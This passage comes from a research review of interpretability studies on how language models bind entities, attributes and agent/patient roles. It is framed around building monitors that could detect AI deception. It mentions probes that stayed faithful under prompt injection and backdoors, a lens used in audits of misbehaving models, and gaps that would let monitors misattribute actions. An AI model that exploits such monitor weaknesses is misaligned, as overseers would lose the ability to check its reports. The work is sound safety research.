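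Their account implies that the activation at "Paris" contains everything the model needs to know about Alice's city, a property they call factorisation. A researcher could test this by giving the model a second text, "Carla lives in Oslo, Dan lives in Lima", and replacing the activation at "Paris" in the first text with the one at "Oslo". Oslo is also in the first pair of its text, so its activation should carry the tag *a*₁. The model should then answer that Alice lives in Oslo and that Bob still lives in Rome. Patches of this kind had the expected effect. When the researchers replaced the activations for both members of the first pair, the model answered correctly about the new person, and questions about the old one produced a roughly even spread of answers.

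The second test, for position independence, checked whether the model finds Bob's city simply because "Rome" is close to "Bob". Transformers receive word order through position encodings, which researchers can change without changing the rest of an activation. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the encodings of the two names until the names had swapped positions, and the answers hardly changed. Shifting the cities instead made the model slightly favour whichever city came later, regardless of whose it was.

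In the most direct test, the researchers swapped the tags. They could not isolate a tag, but they could estimate the difference between two by averaging the activations at the second name over many texts and subtracting the average at the first name. The names varied, so their effects cancelled out and left roughly *e*₂ − *e*₁. Adding this difference to the activations at "Alice" and subtracting it from those at "Bob" swaps their tags, giving Alice the one that matches Rome. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the text.

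| Change | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the places' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Same changes with random vectors | 97–98% | 100% |

The model uses the tags. Swapping one set reversed the model's answers, and swapping both sets restored them because the tags matched again.

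The tags also carried over fairly well from one task to another. When the text contained three pairs, so that guessing would be right 33% of the time, tags estimated from the same task gave 88% accuracy. Tags from a task about fruit gave 80%, from one about coloured shapes 71%, and from one with longer biographical descriptions 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of two families, LLaMA and Pythia, and their interventions worked better in larger models. But one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

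A tag is a direction in activation space, so a defender of the feature view could call it a feature, but it would be an unusual one because it doesn't stand for any concept. Finding *e*₁ at "Alice" is uninformative until someone compares it with the tag at "Paris", so a list of the features at one token could include the tag without showing where Alice lives.

### Turning bindings into statements

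A monitor would need to read bindings as well as swap them. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool that outputs statements in the form lives-in(Alice, Paris). They used Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text described two people, giving a country, a job and a favourite food for each. The tool works as follows:

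1. Four linear probes, one each for names, countries, jobs and foods, check the activation at every token. Each probe outputs a value, such as "Alice", or nothing.
2. For every country, job or food that the probes find, the tool measures how well its tag matches the tag of each name.
3. It attaches the item to the name with the best match.
4. It fills in the relation from the type of item: a country gives "lives in", a job "works as" and a food "likes to eat".

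The second step requires knowing which directions contain the tags. To find them, the researchers took a text with two name-country pairs and erased the binding by moving both tags to their midpoint, so that each answer was equally likely. They then considered nudging the first name's activation by a vector *x* and its country's by a vector *y*, with opposite nudges for the second pair. Let *F*(*x*, *y*) be the average probability of the correct answer. It starts at 0.5 and rises if *x* and *y* match as tags. The second derivative of *F*, taken once with respect to *x* and once with respect to *y*, is a matrix that shows which directions match. The researchers call the space spanned by its strongest directions the binding subspace, and they measure the similarity of two activations by a weighted dot product inside it.

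The researchers built the probes from simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. They scored the probes by how much the decoded statements overlapped with the true ones. The score came within 10% of the score from prompting the model for the same information.

The probes were most useful when the model's answers were wrong. Feng and colleagues tested them with prompt injections (instructions planted in the input), backdoors (bad behaviour that training has attached to a trigger) and gender bias. In all three cases, the decoded statements were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. In the gender bias case, the model seems to have recorded who does which job and then answered from a stereotype. A monitor could flag this mismatch between what the model represents and what it says. Deception also involves such a mismatch,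 but here an attack or a bias caused it, and nothing suggests that the model intended anyone to believe the wrong answer.

The method is hard to extend to relations between agents. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such probes as far from open-ended, because they can only find propositions that someone anticipated, and favors a method that could log whatever a system is thinking. The tool also infers the relation from the type of item. "Alice deceived Bob" and "Alice helped Bob" both link a name to a name, so the type doesn't reveal which relation holds. The similarity measure is symmetric, so Alice matches Bob as well as Bob matches Alice. Even if the relation were known to be deception, the tool could not identify who deceived whom. Feng and colleagues leave role-filler binding to later work.

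### What happens in longer lists

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) moved beyond the easy case of two pairs to lists of up to 20 groups, and found that the models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. For "Where does Bob live?", the positional mechanism retrieves the city in the second pair, where Bob appears. The lexical mechanism retrieves the city that goes with the word "Bob". The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer, found in an earlier step, to the answer "Rome" itself.

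A question like "Who lives in Rome?" seems to need the reflexive mechanism, even though that mechanism looks circular. In "Bob lives in Rome", the activation at "Bob" comes too early to contain anything about Rome, so searching the name activations for a match with "Rome" would fail. The model therefore has to identify Bob in some other way and then use a pointer to retrieve his name.

To separate the mechanisms, the researchers designed pairs of texts in which each one predicts a different answer. With cities, a pair could look like this:

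| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Alice, Paris | Bob, Paris |
| Second pair | Bob, Rome | Alice, Oslo |
| Third pair | Carla, Oslo | Carla, Rome |
| Fourth pair | Dan, Lima | Dan, Lima |
| Question | Where does Dan live? | Where does Alice live? |

The researchers patched the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first prompt. If the activation contains a position ("second pair"), the model should answer "Rome". If it contains the word "Alice", the model should answer "Paris", where Alice lives in the first prompt. If it contains a pointer to "Oslo", the model should answer "Oslo". If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "Lima".

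They ran such tests on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and covered ten tasks in two of them. In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one that position indicated. A formula combining all three mechanisms reproduced the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement, and it also worked on longer texts with other material between the groups.

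These results make a monitor harder to build. In a long transcript with many participants, a monitor that reads only the positional signal could attribute a statement or action to someone mentioned near the right person.

### A grid of entities and relations

A single tag per pair also fails when a person has several attributes. In "Alice was born in Oslo and lives in Paris. Bob was born in Lima and lives in Rome", both Oslo and Paris belong to Alice. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) argue in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that models label each attribute with two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. The numbers follow the order in which the text introduces the entities and the relations.

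| | Relation 1 (born in) | Relation 2 (lives in) |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1 (Alice) | Oslo | Paris |
| Entity 2 (Bob) | Lima | Rome |

They generated texts of this kind in five subject areas and recorded the activations at the attributes (such as "Oslo" and "Paris") in a middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. A linear method predicted both numbers almost perfectly from two to five directions. When they plotted the activations along the two strongest directions, the points formed a rough grid, with entities along one direction and relations along the other.

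The models also used the grid. When the researchers moved an attribute's activation to different points on it, the model's prediction of that attribute as the answer was strongest in the attribute's own cell and weakened smoothly with distance. Larger pushes along the grid's directions substantially reduced accuracy, while pushes along random directions had little or no effect.

Another experiment changed only the relation. The models had to infer the relation from an example in questions like "given like Alice to Oslo, Bob to?", where the correct answer is Lima. Shifting the activation at "Oslo" from relation 1 to relation 2 should make the model favour Rome instead. Across the five subject areas, such shifts lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the expected new one.

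This is closer to representing an event than a shared tag is, because the label for an attribute includes a relation. In "Bob deceived Alice and helped Carla", Alice could be in the cell for Bob and relation 1, and Carla in the cell for Bob and relation 2. A monitor would still have to work out that relation 1 means "deceived", because the number only gives the relation's place in the text.

### Two entities at one token

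In the experiments so far, each token needs to contain information about only one entity. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether one token can contain information about two. They wrote 10,000 prompts that described eight characters in four sentences each. Every description implied one of 15 traits, such as honesty or patience, without naming it. They recorded the activations of Qwen3 32B at the full stops and trained a probe to predict the traits of all the characters introduced by that point. The probe contained several linear classifiers, called slots, and learned which slot to use for which character at each token.

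Over all characters and tokens, the probe was right about 30% of the time with one slot, 47% with two and 56% with four. One slot specialised in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the character described just before. Their weights were nearly orthogonal, with a correlation of 0.11, so "the current character is patient" and "the previous character is patient" are different directions. The second is much like the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predicted. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that people who name SAE features from the immediate context may mislabel those that describe an earlier character.

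The model used the two slots for different purposes. Given "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", it used the information about Alice at Bob's tokens to answer "Who came after Alice?" Steering an activation towards a contrasting trait for the previous character, such as steering the activation at "cool" towards "the previous character is uncool", also made the model more likely to report that two neighbours had conflicting traits. Alice's height could be decoded at Bob's tokens too, but replacing the activations there had almost no effect when the question was whether anyone was tall or what the tall character was called. Only the activations at Alice's own tokens mattered for these questions.

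The slots were also relative when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters. No slot was reserved for the user or the assistant, even when they described themselves. A probe for "the user is honest" that works in the user's turn may therefore fail in the assistant's reply, where the user is the previous character.

Bogdan and Lindsey then tried sentences that could push one token to hold two bindings. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," the word "food" belongs to two events, Alice preparing and Bob consuming. The model had to complete a statement such as "Bob is the one who prepares".

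Qwen3 32B scored barely above chance on 400 such prompts. Larger open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, were often wrong too. A model could score 75% by storing one of the two bindings at each noun and guessing the other, so even that score would not be a success. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest frontier models in the test, succeeded most consistently. Most models were almost perfect when each event had its own sentence, and they also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person comes after the food. The difficulty therefore seems to come from putting two bindings on one token.

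Nobody knows how the frontier models manage it. They may store each person and verb as a combined unit, keep them in separate slots, or spread the two bindings over neighbouring tokens. Each possibility would require a different monitor. The test required an immediate answer, but a model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem by first splitting the sentence in two.

### What makes such mechanisms emerge

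In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to see what leads them to develop mechanisms like these. The main task was to continue an abstract pattern of arbitrary tokens. With words standing in for the tokens, a network that sees "cat dog dog" (rule ABB) and then "sun moon" should add "moon". If the example is "cat dog cat" (rule ABA), it should add "sun".

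To check whether a network represented the abstract roles A and B, researchers subtracted one role's average activation at the example's last token and added the other's. The flip rate is how often this caused the network to give the opposite rule's answer. A high rate means that the network uses a representation of the role that doesn't depend on the particular word. For transformers the size of GPT-2 Small, the flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data was.

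| What varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | about 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 examples) |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% (50 words) | close to 100% (500 words or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Words that occur in only one role | about 0% (all words) | 98% (no words) |

Some networks with a low flip rate still did the task well on new examples. When every word occurred in only one role, a network with a small vocabulary could learn which words were As and which were Bs. Such a network failed when the researchers reversed these assignments. Networks with larger vocabularies passed that test. Training on small vocabularies for much longer also produced a high flip rate.

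The design of the network mattered much less. Removing features of the transformer that seemed useful for symbols left flip rates at 90% or above. Even a multilayer perceptron reached 100%, but it received the whole sequence at once, so it did not need attention heads to carry information between tokens.

Li and Webb repeated the main comparisons on a binding task in the style of Feng and Steinhardt, where the correct continuation of a sequence like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". Swapping the binding IDs at the final "Bob" changed the answer to "friendly" 100% of the time when any word could be an entity or an attribute, but only 44% of the time when each word could be only one or the other. With a vocabulary of five words, the rate was 23%.

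These are toy networks, but they suggest that a language model could also learn to guess roles from nouns such as "scammer" and "victim" instead of binding each noun to its role. Real text has a large vocabulary, which should make a model less likely to learn this shortcut. Sentences like "the victim deceived the scammer" would still be worth including in any test.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

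In all of these accounts, a model tags the tokens it has read and later uses the tags to retrieve an answer. In most of them, the tags reflect the order of the text. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding of position independence, because their test moved activations after the model had already tagged them. The test shows that the model doesn't search by a token's location, but the tag itself could still mean "first pair" or "second pair", and Dai and colleagues do treat it as an index of order.

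Accounts conflict more seriously over what else the marks contain. Feng and Steinhardt hold that only the word and its binding ID matter for answering, whereas the lexical mechanism requires the activation at "Paris" to contain something about "Alice" as well. The difference probably comes from text length. Position is enough when there are only two or three pairs, so an experiment of that size would be unlikely to detect the other mechanisms.

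None of these accounts explains well how models handle change. If Alice later moves to Rome, the model has to either update the binding or combine the two reports when asked where she is. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested this with objects that move between boxes. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activation at the last token did not consistently encode the current contents of all the boxes. A monitor that reads only the last token's activation in a long conversation could similarly miss who currently plans to do what.

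### From attributes to events with two agents

This research is good evidence that language models have general mechanisms for linking items in a text, and that researchers can locate and manipulate them. It rules out the simplest version of the feature view, in which a model contains only a collection of unconnected concepts. It is much weaker evidence that models represent the roles in an event.

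Attributes and entities are usually different kinds of thing. If a monitor links Alice with Paris, only Alice can be the resident, but if it links Alice with Bob, either could be the deceiver. Feng and Steinhardt's two sets of tags, *e* and *a*, might mark the two places in a relation, which would solve this problem. But in their main task, one set always belonged to people and the other to countries, so the difference between the sets could just reflect the kind of word. A researcher could test this by swapping the two kinds of tag in "Alice deceived Bob" and asking the model who deceived whom.

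Passive sentences are another problem, because Alice would be marked first and Bob second in both "Alice deceived Bob" and "Alice was deceived by Bob". The grid could handle this if the model treated "deceived" and "was deceived by" as different relations. A monitor would then have to account for "was deceived by" being the reverse of "deceived".

The sentences about food and drinks are the closest of these tests to real events, since they contain two agents and two actions. But Alice and Bob never act on each other, and the food could not be the agent. Sentences in which either party could fill either role are a more direct test. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues used such sentences in *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026). They read the roles almost perfectly from the full activations of three models, though not from the small "workspace" that some proposed monitors would read.

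## Whether who did what to whom is stored in a readable form

Two studies seem to disagree about whether a language model's activations contain who did what to whom. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found little of this information in the activations of four models. Dawlah and colleagues distinguished agents from patients in three newer models with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy. The newer models are larger, but the two groups also measured different things. Dawlah and colleagues then tested the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words a model is ready to output. Its inventors at Anthropic have suggested using it to monitor models.

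### Similar sentences with opposite roles

Denning and colleagues took 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and rewrote each one in four ways. They compared each version's activation with the original's using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two activations and ignores their lengths. They used BERT (an older model that reads text in both directions), GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. In BERT they took the activation at a special token that stands for the whole input, and in the other models they took the activation at the full stop. They also asked people to rate the similarity of some of the same sentence pairs, and analysed 117 people's answers.

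| Version of "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Similarity rank in all four models | Similarity rank for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Swapped | 1 | Joint 3 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | 2 | Joint 1 |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | 3 | Joint 1 |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Swapped | 4 | Joint 3 |

In the models' activations, the role-swapped version in the first row was closer to the original than the passive version in the second, so meaning did not have the strongest influence on the activations. People, by contrast, rated the role-swapped version as no more similar to the original than the last sentence, which changes the roles, the words and the grammar.

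The ranking shows what influences the activations most, not everything they contain. Word choice matters, because both versions with the original nouns ranked above both versions with synonyms. Word order probably matters too. "The author saved the lawyer" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" both put the author first and the lawyer last, so their noun order differs equally from the original's, but only the first shares its active voice. McCoy and colleagues found that roles based on word position fitted activations at full stops better than roles based on syntax. If that holds here, we would expect the ranking the models produced. A model could also have a separate direction for roles that barely affects the cosine similarity, since it would be one direction among thousands.

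### Searching for a weaker signal

In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues trained classifiers that could pick out role information from any part of the activation. Simple active and passive sentences would have allowed a shortcut, because two sentences with their nouns in opposite orders mean the same thing whenever exactly one of them contains "by". So the researchers wrote sentences about giving, using 12 structures such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They wrote two versions of each structure, one with each person as the giver, and used 50 different sets of words, which made 1,200 sentences.

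The classifier received the difference between two sentences' activations and had to judge whether the giver was the same in both. The researchers trained it on ten of the structures, tested it on the other two, and repeated this for all 66 possible test pairs. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged a little over 60%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures it was tested on. For comparison, about 70% of people rated sentences with matching roles as more similar than sentences with opposite roles.

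This test could underestimate what the activations contain. Suppose a direction scores +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. The difference between two sentences' scores is then 0 if the givers match, and either +2 or −2 if they don't, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier has only one threshold, so it can't separate 0 from both +2 and −2. It would work only if the pairs had a consistent order, such as the sentence with the man as giver always coming first. But the near-perfect scores on some structures suggest this isn't the whole explanation.

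Attention heads gave a clearer result. Denning and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the attention weights between the subject, verb and objects. They could do this only in BERT, because in the other models a word can't attend to later words. The classifier reached 79% accuracy on the best head, and its accuracy stayed almost the same however much the grammar of the two sentences differed. In this head, verbs attended more to agents than to patients, and patients attended more to agents than agents did to patients. The researchers did not intervene on the head, so we don't know whether BERT uses it to work out roles.

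Role information also appears in much smaller models. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four transformers on Wikipedia articles, the largest with 57 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. They froze the layers and trained a linear readout to find the answers to questions like "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. The largest model scored 44.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer. An untrained network of the same design scored 26.1, and training the whole model on the task raised the score to 65.8.

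The frozen models could still adapt somewhat, because the researchers also retrained the embeddings. But a word has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so "dog" starts with the same vector in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". Any later difference between the two vectors has to come from the attention heads. These scores don't show that the models can work out roles from grammar alone, because in ordinary text the likelier agent is often obvious. Denning and colleagues avoided this problem by using sentences in which either participant could plausibly be the agent.

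Griffiths and Musolesi also found neurons that were selective for agents, but their function changed with model size. Switching them off hurt the small models' performance, while in the larger models the neurons seemed to interfere with the task. Similar agent neurons may therefore do different jobs in small and large models.

### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which, unlike probes and classifiers, doesn't need labelled sentences. For every token in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to say that token, immediately or later.

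Let *h*(*t*) be the activation at token *t* in some middle layer, and *z*(*t*′) the last-layer activation at that token or a later one. For their relation maps, Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians, which measure the effects of small changes, over a few examples of one relation. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian ∂*z*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*) over 1,000 varied texts, and over all the tokens in them, to get one matrix for the layer:

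*J* = average of ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)

The Jacobian for a single text combines the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever it is using the concept for in that text. Averaging is meant to leave only the general tendency. To read an activation *h*, the lens computes

scores = *U* · norm(*Jh*)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and *U* is the matrix that turns last-layer activations into a score for each token. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words. Replacing *J* with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

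The lists can include words that appear in neither the input nor the output. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through copying "crookedly", "orange" was at the top of the list in a range of layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

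Gurnee and colleagues call the directions for individual tokens lens vectors. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, a sum of enough lens vectors might match any activation. They therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of only a few lens vectors (usually no more than 25) with positive weights. They compare it to a "global workspace", which in one theory of consciousness holds a small amount of information that many processes in the brain can use.

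The workspace part of a concept's vector contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but it had most of the effect on what the model said. For example, when the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and name it, it chose soccer. When they swapped the lens vectors for soccer and rugby, it answered "Rugby". When they made such swaps with only the workspace parts of the concepts' vectors, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest of the vectors.

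The lens is attractive for monitoring because of these results and because it brought up words like "manipulation" in audits of misbehaving models. But its readout is a bag of concepts. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight", which doesn't show how the three are related. Most readers could guess in this case, but they couldn't tell from "model", "user" and "deceive" who is deceiving whom. The formula has the same limit, because at each layer "user" has one direction and so one score, with no separate score for the user as agent. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the model adds a structure to these concepts that the lens can't detect.

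Anthropic invited an outside review, and the reviewer's team reproduced several of the findings in Qwen3.6-27B. The reviewer found strong evidence that models keep intermediate results in a form that many later computations can use, but considered the lens an approximate way to read them, more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A separate attempt to use the lens on GPT-2 failed. The lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in every layer of the small version and in all but one layer of the medium version. Both versions are tiny compared with Claude, so the lens may not suit models that small.

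### Roles inside and outside the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the workspace contains roles as well as concepts. They wrote sentences in families of four, in which a target person is either the agent or the patient and comes either first or second. The question "Who treated someone?" followed each sentence. The table shows the probabilities of the two answers for one family, in which the target is the doctor.

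| Sentence | Doctor's role | "Doctor" | "Lawyer" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | 99.4% | 0.02% | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | 99.5% | 0.02% | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | 26.7% | 72.6% | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | 8.5% | 90.9% | −2.38 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so they are positive when the model gives "doctor" the higher probability. Across the family, neither word order nor voice alone is enough to identify the role.

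The three noun pairs in the main set were doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. The four types of construction were active and passive sentences, clefts (such as "It was the doctor who treated the nurse"), relative clauses, and sentences about giving. Each combination of noun pair and construction had 50 families, for a total of 600 families and 2,400 sentences.

The researchers used Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, and they describe only the last as trained to follow instructions. About three quarters of the way through each model, they trained linear probes to predict the target's role. The first probe received the full activation, the second only the workspace part, made from up to 16 lens vectors, and the third the remainder. A fourth served as a control, because any small part of an activation is likely to contain less information than the whole.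 It received the activation's values along 16 random directions. The next table shows the probes' accuracy at the end of the sentence, where guessing would give 50%.

| What the probe received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
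| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Removing the workspace hardly affected the probes, and probes on the workspace alone did slightly worse than probes on random directions. Dawlah and colleagues also tried probes that multiply pairs of numbers in the activation, in case linear probes had missed a tensor product, but these did no better on the workspace.

This result may have been affected by the models reading the question after the sentence, since nothing before the end of the sentence indicated that a question about roles would follow. Gurnee and colleagues found that this kind of timing can matter. When they asked Claude to continue a passage in the past tense, the word "past" did not appear in the lens readout. It did appear when they first asked when the events took place, although Claude used the right tense in both cases. A model might similarly put roles into its workspace only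 when a task requires it to name them. Dawlah and colleagues could test this by putting the question before the sentence.

They repeated some of the tests with a variant called the R-lens. In one passage, they mistakenly describe it as a tool that finds relational structures, whereas the Jacobian lens finds concepts. The "R" comes from relevance propagation, a technique that limits how errors build up when researchers compute the Jacobian backwards through the layers. The R-lens gives clearer lists in early layers of larger models, but they are still lists of single words. A null result from both lenses is therefore not evidence from two different kinds of tool.

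### Trying to change the roles

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Dawlah and colleagues also intervened on the model's activations. They fitted a role direction for each person in two ways. The first subtracted the person's average activation as a patient from their average activation as an agent. The second averaged the gradients that show which small changes to the activation most favour the person as the answer to "Who treated someone?" They then added the direction to the person's activation or subtracted it.

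However, a push can change the model's answer without changing how the model represents the event. A push that only makes "doctor" a more likely answer would raise the log-odds by about the same amount in every sentence. In the family above, the log-odds average +8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. If the push adds 1 to both averages, the gap stays the same. But if it makes the model treat the doctor as the agent, it should have the most effect in sentences where the doctor is the patient. For instance, raising the patient average alone to +3.31 would reduce the gap to 5.25. The researchers' binding score is the amount by which the gap shrinks, averaged over pushes towards agent and towards patient.

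Only the second kind of direction was stable enough for this test at the end of the sentence, so the main results come from it. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing in the two directions changed the log-odds by +0.94 and −0.99, while a random push of the same size changed them by −0.01. But the binding score stayed close to zero. The control for this score was a push along a direction fitted for someone who isn't in the sentence, such as a chef. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push gave a score of −0.18 and the control −0.22, so in both cases the gap grew slightly. In Qwen, the push did not even steer the answers consistently. There was no evidence in any of the models that the push had changed which person was represented as the agent.

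This null result is weak, because the researchers' own check on the strength of their edits failed. They swapped the lens vectors for two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have made the other noun a more likely answer. The swap changed that noun's probability by less than half a percentage point in all three models, far below the five points the researchers had required. The role pushes may also have been too narrow, since each changed only one token in one layer, whereas McCoy and colleagues had to edit many tokens to change a role reliably. The researchers also fitted the directions on full activations, not just on the workspace, so the result is only weak evidence about the workspace in particular.

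Ablation gave one positive result. Dawlah and colleagues removed each activation's component along its ten most active lens vectors, then tested naming the agent and recalling which person matched a professional cue. They calculated role-specific loss by subtracting the proportional loss on the recall task from that on the agent task. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, ablation at the person's token lowered accuracy on the agent task from 99% to 74% but left recall accuracy at 92%. The role-specific loss was 27.5% of the original margin, compared with 0.6% after removing random directions. Two other versions of the lens gave similar results.

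Qwen showed no such damage. Gemma-3-12B had almost as large a loss at the person's token, but its recall suffered too, so the researchers could not attribute the loss to roles. Ablation at the end of the sentence had almost no effect in any model. Gemma-3-27B-IT is the larger Gemma and the only instruction-tuned model, so the damage there could come from its size or its instruction tuning. The Qwen model is just as large and showed no damage, which is slight evidence against size.

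So in one model the workspace matters for assigning roles, although a probe can barely read them from it. Binding tags like those Feng and Steinhardt described could explain this, though Dawlah and colleagues did not test that. The model would need a tag linking "doctor" to an event to answer the question, but the tag alone wouldn't indicate whether the doctor was the agent.

### Nouns that the probe has not seen

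The probes that scored 97.5% to 98.9% were trained on data that included the test nouns. Dawlah and colleagues also trained probes on two pairs of nouns and tested them on the third pair. With the full activation at the end of the sentence, accuracy fell to about 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The table shows the probes' accuracy at the target person's token.

| What the probe received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
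|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 59.4% | 64.4% | 60.1% |
| 16 random directions | 71.3% | 61.3% | 57.5% |
| Workspace | 52.4% | 51.4% | 51.0% |

Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the full activation contains a role direction that works for any noun. However, the full activation did much worse than random directions in Qwen and only slightly better in the two Gemma models.

Word order makes these figures hard to interpret. In "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", the activation at "doctor" depends only on the words "The doctor". It is therefore identical in both sentences, and any probe gets one right and the other wrong. The role is available at "doctor" only when the doctor comes second, so no probe could average more than 75% on such a family. Scores of about 60% are thus better than they look, and the random directions in Qwen came close to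 the maximum.

But a probe could also reach 75% without detecting agents. When the doctor comes second, the doctor is the agent exactly when the verb is passive. A probe that answered "agent" after a passive verb and "patient" otherwise would get both of these sentences right, along with one of the two where the doctor comes first. This rule works for any pair of nouns, so the scores at the person's token could come from a direction for passive verbs rather than agents. A better test would read a later token, after the model has seen the whole event.

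The end of the sentence is such a token, and tensor products suggest why a probe might fail to transfer there. This is an inference, not something that Dawlah and colleagues tested. Suppose the activation at the full stop combines fillers with the role matrices described earlier, *A* for agents and *P* for patients. Swapping the doctor and the nurse then changes it by

(*A* − *P*)(doctor − nurse)

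A probe trained on this pair would learn that direction. Swapping the driver and the passenger changes the activation by (*A* − *P*)(driver − passenger), which may point in a direction unrelated to the one the probe learned. The probe would then be very accurate for the nouns in its training data and no better than chance for new ones, even though the model stored roles the same way for every noun.

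This would also help explain the results of Denning and colleagues. Their classifier had to work for 50 sets of words at once, and if roles and fillers are multiplied together, each set would need its own direction. An attention weight, by contrast, records only how much one word attends to another, so a head that attends from the verb to the agent can give similar weights whoever the agent is.

However, the tensor-product account predicts scores of about 50% for new nouns, not 28%. If doctors and teachers share something with drivers that nurses and students don't, it predicts scores above 50%. The low scores probably have another cause. With the workspace alone, the accuracy at the end of the sentence was 32.0% in all three models, and three different networks are unlikely to score the same. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the low scores to how they set up the probes. Until someone finds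 the fault, these scores are not evidence for or against a general direction for agents.

Zhang and McCoy's fits support the tensor-product account better. Their derived probes worked well even though the probes used the same vector for an occupation in both roles. Zhang and McCoy also read language models at the full stop in the last layer, where Denning and colleagues had found little. But they could not tell from their sentences whether the probes tracked agents, grammatical subjects or first nouns.

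Models that answer questions about images offer a possible counterexample. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) describes a direction in these models, estimated on synthetic data, for the roles of target and reference. If a cup is to the left of a plate, the cup is the target and the plate is the reference. Steering along this direction made the models' answers to paired questions more consistent, including on other datasets. So a role can have a direction that works for many objects, at least for spatial relations. But being the target in a question about position is quite different from being the agent of an action, and the direction might only mark which object the question is about.

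Together, the experiments are good evidence that current models represent who did what to whom and that a probe can read this information for familiar nouns. There is much weaker evidence that a single direction marks the agent, whoever it is. A monitor for deception might work without such a direction if it only has to recognise a few parties, but its developers would have to train and test it on the different names for each, such as "the assistant", "I" and the product's name for the model.

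## Whether models represent one agent's beliefs and intentions about another

Telling a lie from an honest mistake requires knowing what the speaker believes and intends, not just who said what to whom. Suppose a broker tells a client that a fund is safe. The client's belief that the fund is safe is about the world, while the broker's belief that the client trusts the fund is about another person's belief. The broker also has an intention towards the client, which is to make the client trust the fund.

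Researchers have good evidence of how some models track characters' beliefs about the world, at least in very short stories. They have less evidence on beliefs about beliefs, and almost none on intentions towards others.

### How a model looks up what Bob believes

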